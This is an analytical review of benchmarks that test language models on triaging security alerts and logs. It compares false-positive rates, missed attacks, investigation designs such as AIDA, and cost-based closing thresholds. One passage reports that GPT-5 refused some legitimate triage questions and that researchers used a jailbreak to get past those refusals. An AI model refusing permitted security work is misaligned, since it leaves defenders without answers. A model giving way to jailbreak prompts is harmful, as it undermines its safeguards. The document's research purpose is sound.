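Anand and colleagues read the models' written reasons for the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of them, the reasons relied heavily on names. Several models took scripts called "invis.vbs" and "login_keys_64bit.bat" as signs of password theft. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a scheduled task called "clear_logs" as "the most damning evidence", and GPT-5 objected to the same task because it ran a file called "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat".

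The name of a task or process is some evidence of whether it is malicious. The wholesaler's attacker did clear the event logs, but administrators also schedule the deletion of old logs, and they tend to give such tasks plain names. Plain names also helped in volGPT, an early ransomware test, where the ransomware processes had names like "cerber". An attacker can choose a less revealing name, and AuditBench includes no attacks designed to deceive a language model.

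In 17 of the 19 cases, the reasons also included the sequence of events, such as a system service starting a command shell, which then started a script. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one such chain "highly alarming", although Windows starts ordinary scheduled tasks in much the same way. Some of the reasons also included a large amount of activity in a short time.

A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Renaming the scripts and rerunning the test would be one way to check. The 19 shared errors may also be unrepresentative, since 350 others came from only one or two models. Four of the 19 may not have been errors, because they involved activity, such as switching off system integrity checks, that is labelled benign in OpTC but that another security team might want to investigate.

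Anand and colleagues suggest combining several models to reduce false positives, because most errors came from one or two models. For triage, however, a rule requiring four votes out of five would have raised 14 false alarms, compared with 15 from GPT-5 alone. At least four models wrongly flagged each of those 14 harmless blocks.

### Log format, block size and wording

The results above use a condensed log format. A program called SPADE turns the raw records into lines that each link two things, for example a process and the file it wrote. This shortened one Windows recording from 1.2 million lines to about 5,200. Anand and colleagues could compare the raw and condensed formats for the Linux recordings, but the raw Windows logs were too long to test.

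On the same five harmless recordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised 18 false alarms with the condensed format and two with the raw one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 18 and seven. GPT-5 mini found none of three attacks in the condensed format and all three in the raw one. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the condensed format in every task. These samples are small, and lateral movement had only one attack to compare. But of 75 false positives on recordings available in both formats, the same model repeated only one in the other format, which suggests that the models had no stable judgement of the activity itself.

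Block size also affects results, although Anand and colleagues call performance "fairly stable". With 400 lines per block, the size used for the main results, both Gemini models found all five laboratory exfiltrations. With 200, 800 or 1,600 lines, they found two or three. In triage, the false-positive rate alone can mislead. As blocks grew from 200 to 1,600 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 74% to 100%, but its false alarms fell from 29 to seven because there were fewer blocks to flag.

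The researchers also compared two versions of their instructions. In the second, they told the model what attackers typically do and which files to ignore, and asked it to weigh the evidence for and against an attack. For exfiltration, F1 rose from 0.12 to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.04 to 0.40 for Llama. For triage, F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.45 for Llama but fell from 0.22 to 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

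Most of the second version's improvement seems to come from a stricter threshold, although Anand and colleagues attribute most of it to the added detail. The second version also introduced the three suspicion ratings, and the scores count only "high" as an attack verdict. If "medium" counts too, F1 for exfiltration drops back to 0.22 for GPT-5 mini and 0.08 for Llama. The researchers wrote the second version after looking at false positives from their own test recordings, which makes its scores somewhat optimistic.

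The threshold also explains much of the difference between models. When "medium" ratings are included, Llama's false-positive rate in triage rises from 14% to 81%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's at "high". Llama evidently flagged about as much of the harmless activity as Gemini did, but rated most of it "medium". For GPT-5 on lateral movement, the looser threshold is an improvement, raising recall from 2 to 9 of 24 attacks while adding few false positives.

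### SIABench: one alert and a short recording

In SIABench's triage test, the model receives the text of an alert from Snort or Suricata and a recording of about 10,000 network packets. It can run command-line tools on the recording before deciding whether the alert is a true or a false positive. Jajodia and colleagues took 100 alerts from the TII-SSRC-23 data set and 35 from CIC-IDS2017, which has well-documented labelling faults.

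| Model | TII-SSRC-23: attacks found | TII-SSRC-23: false alarms recognised | CIC-IDS2017: attacks found | CIC-IDS2017: false alarms recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| **DeepSeek-Reasoner** | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

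GPT-5's accuracy was 98% on the first set and 97.1% on the second. The second set contained only five attacks, so its accuracy figure is almost no evidence of how often the model misses attacks. Finding four of five gives a 95% Wilson interval for recall of 38% to 96%. A program that always answered "false positive" would have an accuracy of 86% on that set, the same as DeepSeek-Reasoner (own calculations). Each of the four models missed one attack, possibly the same one, and a wrong label in the data set could be the reason.

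The absence of false positives is better supported. GPT-5 produced none in 80 harmless alerts, so its true false-positive rate on such alerts is probably below 3.7%. If 1% of a SOC's alerts came from attacks and the false-positive rate were 3.7%, precision would be only about 20% (own calculations).

Older and smaller models did much worse. GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, accepted 34 of the 80 false alarms as real. GPT-5 refused some of the questions as violations of its usage policy, so Jajodia and colleagues used a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to bypass such refusals, to make it complete every case. A SOC that doesn't do this may get no answer on some alerts.

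### Why the two tests differ

Much of the apparent conflict between AuditBench and SIABench comes from testing different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, which had the highest false-positive rates in AuditBench, were not in SIABench's triage test. Only GPT-5 was in both, and its false-positive rate was 9% in AuditBench and zero in SIABench.

That smaller gap has several plausible causes, including differences between the tasks. A SIABench alert names the rule, addresses and ports, so the model can check a specific claim against the packets, and the question presents "false positive" as an ordinary answer. In AuditBench, the model looks for anything hostile in a block of up to 400 lines. It also reads the block only once, whereas the SIABench agent can query its packet recording repeatedly.

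The amount of log data per verdict matters at least as much. In SIABench, a model gives one verdict per alert. The harmless AuditBench scenarios have two to 28 blocks each, and a model can raise a false alarm on any of them. If GPT-5 flagged each block independently with a probability of 9%, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 55% of these scenarios (own calculation).

The harmless material in TII-SSRC-23 also differs from that in AuditBench. Its benign and malicious traffic are in separate recordings. The benign traffic is audio, video, text and background traffic. The attacks include floods of requests and password guessing, which should be easy to spot in 10,000 packets. The recordings presumably also contain few of the script and task names that misled models in AuditBench.

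The base rate only partly explains the difference between the SIABench and AuditBench results. Adding attacks to a test doesn't change the false-positive rate unless the model adjusts its verdicts to how common it expects attacks to be. Attacks also make up a similar share of cases in both tests, at 41% of SIABench alerts and 40% of AuditBench triage scenarios. The base rate does affect precision and accuracy, and AuditBench's F1 is lower still because it counts attacks by scenario and false positives by block. GPT-5 found ten attacks and raised 15 false positives, so its precision was 40%, although it classified 91% of harmless blocks correctly.

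Neither paper separates these factors experimentally. That would require giving the same model the same harmless activity twice, once as a block of log and once as an alert with a recording.

### Twenty-five investigations and eleven newer cases

SIABench's 25 investigations contain only attacks, so they measure how well a model reconstructs an intrusion, not how often it raises a false alarm.

Jajodia and colleagues tested 11 models. In an average case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 81%, compared with 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58% for GPT-4o, both from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 cases, and GPT-5 in only five. Both recognised scans well but were weaker at identifying how the attacker first got in, which in the wholesaler's case would be Monday's logon. They answered 71% and 67% of those questions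 correctly, respectively.

The newer models' failures are also harder to notice, because a larger share of them look like finished answers. GPT-4o gave up on 26% of the questions and answered 19% wrongly. GPT-5 made fewer errors overall and gave up on fewer than 1% of the questions, but 15% of its answers were wrong.

The wording of a question could decide the result. When Jajodia and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini which address was responsible for a port scan, it picked the wrong machine. When they asked whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, from which address, it counted connections by port and found the right one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with more neutral wording. It found an address when asked for that of a "PHP file", but when asked about a "file", it searched for programs and archives and found nothing.

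To check whether models had memorised the published solutions, Jajodia and colleagues added network cases published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 60% of the 68 questions on seven of these cases, and GPT-4o answered 37%. GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of the 20 questions (85%) on four others, and GPT-4o answered 15 (75%).

The evidence is mixed for the researchers' conclusion that memorisation had little influence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored lower on the seven new cases than on the original 25, perhaps because they had seen some of the old solutions or because the new cases were harder. GPT-5 scored 85%, but on cases that were apparently easy, since GPT-4o did twice as well on them as on the other seven. There were only 20 questions, so the Wilson interval for GPT-5's score runs from 64% to 95%. The triage alerts had no such check, and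 both data sets behind them were public before GPT-5's training data ended.

### Training a model to reason about detections

The models discussed so far were general-purpose and had not been trained for the task. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a model for triage at the security company CrowdStrike. Their data are Windows alerts that analysts in a large SOC had labelled malicious or benign. They used 388,336 alerts from eight weeks for training, 59,162 from the next two weeks for validation (choosing settings) and 42,686 from the week after that for the final test. Splitting the data by date is realistic because a SOC also applies a model trained on past alerts to new ones.

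The researchers started with Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from Nvidia with 30 billion parameters. First, a program rewrote the model's instructions and kept the versions that worked best. Next, the model wrote out its reasoning on training alerts, and the researchers trained it on the attempts that reached the right label. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for a correct label in the right format. Accuracy on the test week rose from 66.1% with the improved instructions alone to 82.6% after all three stages.

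When a model assigns a label directly, the label's probability can serve as a confidence score. This does not work if the model writes its reasoning first, because once it has written "the detection is malicious", it gives the matching label a probability close to 100% whether or not the label is right. Khanna and colleagues therefore trained a second copy of the model, a calibrator, to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict and estimate the chance that the verdict is correct. Without training, the calibrator gave nearly every verdict a confidence of about 73%, so no threshold could pick out the reliable ones.

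The reasoning system was compared with the same Nemotron model trained to output only a label. For both systems, a high-confidence threshold was set on the validation weeks, with a target of 98% precision on alerts closed as benign and 99% on alerts marked as malicious. On the test week, the reasoning system closed 64.8% of the benign alerts and marked 53.0% of the malicious ones, compared with 21.8% and 34.7% for the label-only model.

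The reasoning system's gain in closing harmless alerts is smaller than it looks, because its precision on closed alerts fell from 98.0% in validation to 90.8% in the test week, while the simpler model's stayed at 98.3%. Judging by results on a sample of 1,000, about 61% of the test alerts were malicious. At that rate, for every 1,000 alerts, the reasoning system would close 253 harmless ones and 26 attacks, and the simpler model would close 85 harmless ones and one or two attacks (own calculation). With a looser threshold, the simpler model closed 75.6% of harmless alerts at 89.2% precision, so the two systems perform similarly at around 90% precision. The reasoning system's gain on malicious alerts held up much better, because both systems had about the same precision there.

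In an early experiment, the program that rewrote the instructions produced a prompt with rigid rules, such as calling an alert benign if the file was common enough. That prompt reached about 87.5% accuracy on the validation data, and the fully trained model later reached 87.7% on a sample of the same data. Khanna and colleagues rejected the rules because they gave analysts no useful explanation and made confidence harder to estimate. These objections are reasonable, but the result suggests that training improved explanations and confidence estimates more than accuracy.

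General-purpose models did poorly on the sample of 1,000, and they erred in the opposite direction from those in AuditBench. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 97% of the benign alerts but only 47% of the malicious ones. The figures were 86% and 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 91% and 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Their lower accuracy (55–67%) is expected because they had no training examples. In SIABench, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 54 of 55 attacks, so a model family can detect nearly all attacks in one kind of evidence and still miss many in another.

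Canale found the same danger in a simulated company. A language model received each alert with its evidence and closed about 90% of the false positives, reducing them from 33 a day to about three. It also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included an attack. As a result, the analysts' queue was missing 12 to 17 of the 39 attack cases that the detectors had caught.

### Giving the model a selection

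A full log is often too long for a model to read at once. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses software to choose the evidence. Prepared searches first reduce the log to summaries, such as a list of the addresses that triggered the most alerts. For each question, the system then retrieves the seven summaries closest to it in meaning and passes them to the model.

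Language models answered 129 questions about 17 malware infections and were scored on recall, the share of the expected facts they found, such as the infected machine or the attacker's servers. Average recall was 94% for Claude Sonnet 4, 89% for DeepSeek V3, 81% for Llama 3.1 70B and 64–69% for four OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. The differences were largest on questions whose answer was spread over several summaries, where Claude found 89% of the facts and the OpenAI models about half. With a single summary, the order was reversed, and Claude scored 39%, partly because it tended to answer "Not found", while most of the OpenAI models scored 46%.

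Whether retrieval itself helps is less certain. Cadet and colleagues compared it with raw logs on one infection with 3,694 records. Claude's recall was 100% with retrieval and 50% without, but without retrieval it received only the first 158 records, and the OpenAI models received 22. The attacker's servers appeared later in the log, so the models couldn't report them, and a random selection of records might have fixed this too. The researchers had also developed their searches for the types of attack in the test. The test included no harmless cases, so it gives no false-positive rate to compare with AuditBench or SIABench.

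### Simple detectors and newer models

*From Noise to Signal* (2026) compares language models with conventional security software on the same logs, which most of these tests do not do. Of 75 scenarios, 51 contained an anomaly and 24 were normal. A Llama model from Meta found 45 of the anomalies and raised two false alarms, and the small Qwen 2.5 7B, from 2024, found 35 and raised one. The open-source SIEM Wazuh found 16 and raised one false alarm, and OpenSearch, a search and analysis tool, found 13 and raised none. On this material, the language models found far more anomalies with few extra false alarms, though 24 normal scenarios are too few to measure a low false-positive rate.

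All the models named so far were released before mid-2026. Newer tests include *SecLog-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about security logs, published in October. *Choose your fighter* (Bianco, 2026), published in August, reports a trial at Cisco Talos of 66 combinations of Anthropic and OpenAI models with different reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before answering. The models examined 80,054 log records and had to judge whether the data were real or artificial.

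More reasoning often raised the cost without improving the score, and sometimes the score fell. Some combinations with a good median score occasionally had a bad run, which Bianco considers a serious drawback for a SOC. The ranking of models is harder to apply to triage, because the task involved no attack verdicts and every model received the same artificial data set, so a model that called everything artificial would have earned a perfect score.

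## How an investigating model comes to close a real attack

An investigating model has to find its own evidence, whereas researchers or their software chose it in most of the tests described so far. One badly chosen search can lead the model to close a real attack.

Suppose the wholesaler's SIEM raises an alert on Tuesday because an administrator's account has logged on to the domain controller at an unusual hour. The model searches for failed logons to that account in the previous hour, in case someone was guessing the password. It finds none and closes the alert. But the attacker had stolen the password, so this search would have found nothing whether the attacker or the administrator had logged on. A search for the machine the logon came from would have led to the file server, and from there to the accountant's session on Monday.

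### One alert and a search function

ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026, tests this kind of work. They created its 1,247 alerts by replaying four days of logs from one of the simulated AIT companies into the SIEM Wazuh. Of these alerts, 225 are labelled as attacks.

The model starts with a single alert. It can fetch other alerts by rule, machine and time, search the records for an address or user name, count alerts, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up a machine's name. It then escalates or closes the alert and gives a reason.

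Tsegai and colleagues organised the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in five ways. (Some of the counts below are own calculations from the published rates.)

| Approach | How the model works | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct-Prompt** | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40%) | 1 |
| **ReAct** | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 (52%) | 15 |
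| **Self-Consistency** | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54%) | 3 |
| **Self-Refine** | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) | 65 |
| **Chain-of-Verification (CoVe)** | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions and revises its verdict | 158 (70%) | 69 |

Every approach closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The simplest one found the most attacks and used the fewest tokens (pieces of text read or written), about 5,100 per alert compared with 33,400 for CoVe. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models may well make fewer errors, but the traces of these 6,235 investigations show how the errors happen.

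The approaches often missed different alerts. All five closed 26 of the attack alerts, but at least one escalated each of the other 199. A SOC that ran all five and escalated whenever any of them did would have caught 88% of the attack alerts and raised 143 false positives (own calculation). Self-Consistency, which instead takes a majority vote, raised fewer false positives than a single ReAct investigation but closed six more attack alerts.

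### Searches that find nothing

The model closed an attack alert 602 times across the five approaches. In 211 of these cases, none of its searches had returned any records.

ReAct found no records for 70 of the attack alerts and closed 69 of them. It closed 47 of the 155 attack alerts for which it found at least one record. Direct-Prompt also closed 47 attack alerts after finding records, so the difference of 25 misses between the two approaches comes entirely from investigations that found no records (own calculations from the published rates).

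An empty result can be good evidence that an alert is harmless, but only if the same search would probably have found something in an attack:

odds of an attack after the search = odds before × P(empty | attack) / P(empty | harmless).

A ratio well below 1 is a reason to close the alert. In ALERT-BENCH, the ratio was close to 1. The model closed the alert without finding any records in 211 of 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (19%) and in 937 of 5,110 investigations of harmless ones (18%). In this sample, finding nothing was therefore no evidence that an alert was harmless (own calculation). Most of these closures were still correct, but only because 82% of the alerts in the sample were harmless.

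Continuing to search didn't reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty results. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because alerts with few related records are harder to judge. But a badly chosen search can also cause a miss, as one case from another simulated company shows. The alert concerned one request from an attacker who was trying a long list of web addresses on a server. The model searched for the requested path, which appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert, and the model closed it. A search for the attacker's network address would presumably have returned all of the attacker's requests.

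### A second look at the same evidence

Self-Refine and CoVe both prompt the model to check its verdict, and both introduced more errors than they corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 correct ones wrong.

Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its false positives from 8 to 65, whereas CoVe reduced the number of attacks found from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new records and was only reinterpreting those it had already read.

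Reviewing verdicts is hard when most of them are right. About 90% were correct before the review, so changing verdicts at random would have introduced about nine errors for each one it corrected. The model introduced about five for each one it corrected, which is better than chance but still far too many (own calculation).

*SAFE* (2026), which proposes a separate checking model for multi-step questions, cites earlier findings that language models often can't correct their own reasoning without outside information. This weakness may depend on training, however. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. The ALERT-BENCH result therefore applies to a general-purpose model that has only been told to check its work.

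### No extra evidence before closing

A careful investigator would search harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, because a closed alert may never be looked at again. None of the five approaches required this, and the model made roughly as many searches before closing as before escalating (the ratio ranged from 0.86 to 1.25).

In four of the five approaches, the model had run fewer searches that returned records when it closed an alert than when it escalated one. ReAct averaged 0.92 such searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating, while CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Some difference is to be expected, because a model that finds signs of an attack escalates. But the model still had less information when it closed alerts, even though closing is the hardest decision to reverse.

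### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these three faults. The system divides the work among four roles. Three are separate uses of the language model, each with its own instructions, and the fourth is an ordinary program.

1. The "Strategist" decides what to look for, and the program, called the "Executor", runs the search. The Executor records whether the search found something, found nothing or failed, in a ledger that allows additions but no changes. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite its evidence.
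2. The "Adversary" receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks whether the cited facts are in the ledger. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that specific evidence is missing.
3. The "Judge" weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To close, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing. If something important is missing, it can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in total.

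In one example, the alert was for a successful login to a mail server from an internal address. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes, took them for an automated attack and proposed escalating with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same records. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

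AIDA, again using GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, closed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the sample, and only 12 of those were false positives. Escalating every attack and nothing else would have meant escalating 18.0%. AIDA's F1 was 0.958, compared with 0.744 for Direct-Prompt. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the cheapest of the five approaches.

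### Where the improvement comes from

The Adversary and the Judge did not reverse any of the Strategist's decisions to close an attack alert. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them escalations of harmless alerts, and never ordered a second round. If the Strategist's verdicts had stood, AIDA would have closed the same seven attack alerts and raised 43 false positives instead of 12 (own calculation).

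A smaller experiment with 300 alerts, 54 of them attack alerts, supports the same conclusion. The Strategist alone and the complete system each found 50 attack alerts. Adding the other two roles reduced the false positives from five to one but increased the tokens per alert from about 6,700 to 37,000. When the Adversary made the final decision instead of the Judge, there were nine false positives. Hiding the reasoning behind a verdict from the reviewer is therefore not enough to make the review reliable.

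The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of why it missed so few attacks when the same model with the same search tools had missed at least 40%. They tell the model that missing an attack is much worse than escalating a harmless alert, and that it should try other searches when the first ones find little. They also tell it that in a scan, the text of the alert may be the only sign of an attack.

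That last hint fits this test closely, since nearly all of the test's attack alerts come from scans. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated company. Giving Direct-Prompt and ReAct the same instructions would show how much of the improvement requires four roles.

The test on a second simulated company is more independent because the researchers had fixed the instructions beforehand. The attack on this company includes password cracking and data theft. Among 337 alerts, AIDA found 19 of the 20 that belonged to the attack and raised two false positives. With so few attack alerts, the Wilson interval for its recall is wide, from 76% to 99% (own calculation).

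Both companies come from the same AIT project, whose simulated attacks do not always follow a realistic sequence. *DeepChronos* (2026), a study of multi-step attacks, explains that the data theft starts near the beginning of the simulation, before the scanning, to challenge detectors that learn from attack-free data. Attackers normally have to break in before they can steal anything, so knowing the usual order of an attack gives a model little help here.

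AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the language model it uses. On the 300 alerts, it reached an F1 of 0.952 with the small open model Qwen3.5 9B, but 0.717 with the much larger GPT-OSS 120B and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B.

### A filter with two rule numbers

The two web-server rules that produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones are Wazuh rules 31101 and 31151. Rule 31101 raises an alert when the server answers a request with an error. Rule 31151 builds on it and looks for repeated errors caused by the same address, with a frequency setting of 14 in 90 seconds, according to a reply to benabdelaziz's *Problem with detecting brute force attacks on HTTP in Wazuh* (2024).

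A filter that escalates only these two rule numbers would have

F1 = (2 × 220) / (2 × 220 + 0 + 5) = 0.989.

The filter's score is this report's own calculation, made with the labels in view, so comparing it with AIDA's is not fair. A SOC couldn't know in advance that these two rules would never be wrong, and on a public website they would also fire on broken links. But the filter is a line of code that does no investigating, and its F1 is higher than AIDA's 0.958, so a high score on this sample doesn't prove that a system investigates well. The model sees the rule number and description in the alert, and could score almost as well by treating that description as proof.

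The five attack alerts that the filter would miss are a harder test. AIDA closed all three alerts from the scan for network services and one of the two raised when the attacker gained administrator rights. Five alerts are far too few to estimate a miss rate, but they include the most serious step of the attack.

A simple baseline would be fairer if its principles were chosen before anyone looked at the labels. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* tests such a method, which needs neither a language model nor training data. It gives an alert a higher score if its rule is rated severe or rarely triggers, if many alerts or many different kinds of alert affect the same machine in a short time, or if the alerts don't recur at regular intervals. On eight sets of alerts, one of them from the AIT logs, the method's average area under the ROC curve was 0.92, versus 0.72 for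 ranking by severity alone. The researchers propose it as a baseline for language-model triage, and a comparison on ALERT-BENCH would be easy to run.

### Does a SOC want every scan escalated?

All 220 of these web alerts come from scanning, and a SOC that escalated every scan of a public server would have little time for other work. At the supercomputing centre studied by Yang and colleagues, scanning accounted for 96.7% of the alerts from blocked attack attempts, and a router blocked the addresses automatically, without involving an analyst. The software company Elastic rates a similar alert in its SIEM, *Web Server Potential Spike in Error Response Codes*, as low severity, with a risk score of 21.

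Elastic's *Web Server Discovery or Fuzzing Activity* advises analysts to decide which scans matter by checking whether any requests succeeded, whether they reached sensitive files such as backups, and whether login attempts from the same source followed. These checks are sensible for a model too, and their results would be a better basis for a label than whether the alert matches an attack step.

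However, ignoring all scans can discard evidence of a real attack. The attacker who broke into the supercomputing centre's database server in November 2021 had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier. The scans, whose targets included that server, raised five alerts, but the break-in raised none.

In ALERT-BENCH, the attacker later gained administrator rights, so a SOC would have wanted to know about the scan. But all 225 attack alerts belong to the same attack, and each of the five approaches escalated some of them. CoVe, the least successful, escalated 67. No approach missed the attack entirely, so the miss rates of 40% to 70% measure how often the model misjudged an alert, not how often an attack would have gone unnoticed.

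### Attacks that disappear from the queue

Canale's simulation, published in November 2026, counts whole attacks. The simulated company has 200 employees and 35 sources of logs, and is modelled on Google's public descriptions of Google's systems. The simulation includes 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

A two-day run contained 73 attack cases, and the detection software raised at least one alert for 39 of them. For each alert, the triaging language model received up to 25 of the underlying events, along with background on the person, machine or service involved, such as an employee's role and usual working hours.

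Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false positives but left 12 of the 39 detected attack cases with no alert. The cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite left 17. In these cases, the models read real records of an attack and judged them harmless. Neither model cited an event that was missing from its input, so invented evidence did not cause the errors.

When Gemini 4 could run its own searches, it left nine attack cases without an alert instead of 12. But it also produced 9.3 false positives a day instead of 3.3, so it may mainly have become more likely to escalate.

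Without the background information, the share of all 73 attack cases that flash-lite's triage did not dismiss fell from 30% to 21%, and false positives did not decrease. A SOC that connects a model to its alerts but not to its staff and equipment records is likely to get worse results than a test that supplies both.

### A fixed limit on what the model may close

Canale first tried a simple safeguard. Ordinary software overruled the model unless its stated confidence was at least 90% and the detectors' risk score for the alert was below 0.9. This restored six of the 17 attack cases that flash-lite had lost, but added 4.6 false positives a day.

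The complete pipeline also limits which alerts the model can close. It sends rare and severe signals straight to the analysts, along with alerts that have a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model assesses only the rest, and it can close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 90%.

The pipeline also gives the model better alerts. Its detection software links accounts, machines and services that appear together in the logs, and passes some of the risk from one to the others. An attack that moves between systems therefore tends to raise several alerts.

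The table shows the results with Gemini 4. Canale generated the fresh runs after fixing the design. (Some of the totals are own calculations from the published counts.)

| | First three runs | Three fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack cases** | 209 | 216 |
| **Detected before the model's triage** | 127 | 128 |
| **Detected cases left with no alert by the model** | 0 | 4 |
| **False positives a day, before and after triage** | 17.8 and 5.8 | 20.0 and 5.8 |

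In the first three runs, 102 of the 127 detected attack cases would have reached the analysts whatever the model answered. The other 25 depended on its verdict, and it lost none of them. Losing none of 25 is consistent with a true loss rate of up to 11% (own calculation, one-sided 95% bound), so the four losses in the fresh runs are not very surprising.

In the first three runs, the model still mistakenly closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack. Each attack had at least one other alert that stayed open, so none was hidden from the analysts. The drawback is that they receive several alerts for the same attack and have to recognise that these belong together.

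Canale also replayed the recorded answers with parts of the pipeline switched off. Without the conditions on confidence and risk, Gemini 4 would have lost four attack cases in the first three runs. The quality of the alerts made a larger difference. In one run, 67% of all attack cases survived Gemini 4's triage with the complete pipeline, compared with 37% when the detection software treated each account or machine separately. Both versions let through 3.3 false positives a day.

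A fixed policy doesn't make every model safe to use. A small model trained on labelled alerts, used in place of Gemini, lost 15 of the 25 attack cases that depended on it. Its confidence score was 90% every time, so the confidence condition never stopped it. A version with a second round of the same training lost none, but let through 10.2 false positives a day instead of 5.8. Canale also found that attacker-controlled text can raise the miss rate.

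### Attack types the rules were not tuned for

More attacks were missed before the model was involved than through its verdicts. In the first three runs, the detection software raised no alert for 82 of the 209 attack cases, and even careful triage cannot catch an attack that raised no alert.

Most of the missed attacks were of unfamiliar types. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 types of attack and added ten more types afterwards. The pipeline detected 113 of 128 cases of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 cases of the new ones (17%). In the fresh runs, the detection software found 112 of 133 familiar cases and 16 of 83 new ones. A SOC that tests such a pipeline only on types of attack its rules already cover would measure a recall of nearly 90% and could badly overestimate how well the pipeline detects new types.

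The simulated company is also an unusually favourable place to look for attacks. There are about 49 a day in the two-day runs, and every system keeps complete logs that the software can link to the right person and machine. Canale also tried the detection methods on real logon records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where there were no other logs to combine with them. When allowed 100 false positives a day, the methods raised only one alert for a red team's activity, covering 19 of its 169 recorded actions.

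## What misses and false alarms cost

Canale's fixed policy lets the model close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 90%. If that confidence is accurate, up to one in ten of the alerts closed at exactly that limit would come from an attack. Whether the limit is too low or too high depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms each cause.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, C_FP the cost of a needless review and C_FN the cost of a miss. Closing the alert costs p × C_FN on average, and escalating it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Closing is cheaper when

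p < C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Elkan's general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) applied it to detecting attacks on computers. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use it to decide whether to close or escalate alerts. They assume that a miss costs ten times as much as a needless review, which gives a probability threshold for escalation of 1/11, or 9.1%.

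Ten to one is a very low ratio for ransomware. Suppose an analyst at the wholesaler costs €60 an hour and spends 20 minutes on each review, so C_FP is €20, and a ransomware attack would cost €2 million. The threshold is then about 1 in 100,000. The table shows how the threshold changes with both costs.

| Cost of a review | Loss of €50,000 | Loss of €2 million | Loss of €100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
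| **€5** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 20 million |
| **€20** | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 million |
| **€200** | 1 in 250 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

Few systems come close to these figures. If one alert in a thousand were an attack, about 1 in 25,000 of the SIR-Bench agent's closures would be a miss. At €20 a review, letting the agent close alerts without review is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than about €500,000. The reasoning model that Khanna and colleagues trained would close about 26 attack alerts for every 253 harmless ones, which is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than €200, the cost of ten needless reviews (own calculations).

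Taken literally, though, the rule can lead to reviews that cost far more than they could save. At the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, about 1 in 10,000 of 115 million alerts belonged to a successful attack. If each successful attack caused a loss of €2 million, analysts following the rule would review every alert, at a cost of €2.3 billion. The centre suffered 11 successful attacks in that time, so preventing all of them would have saved only €22 million (own calculation). The rule overestimates the savings because it counts the full loss from an attack again for each of the thousands of alerts that those 11 attacks raised.

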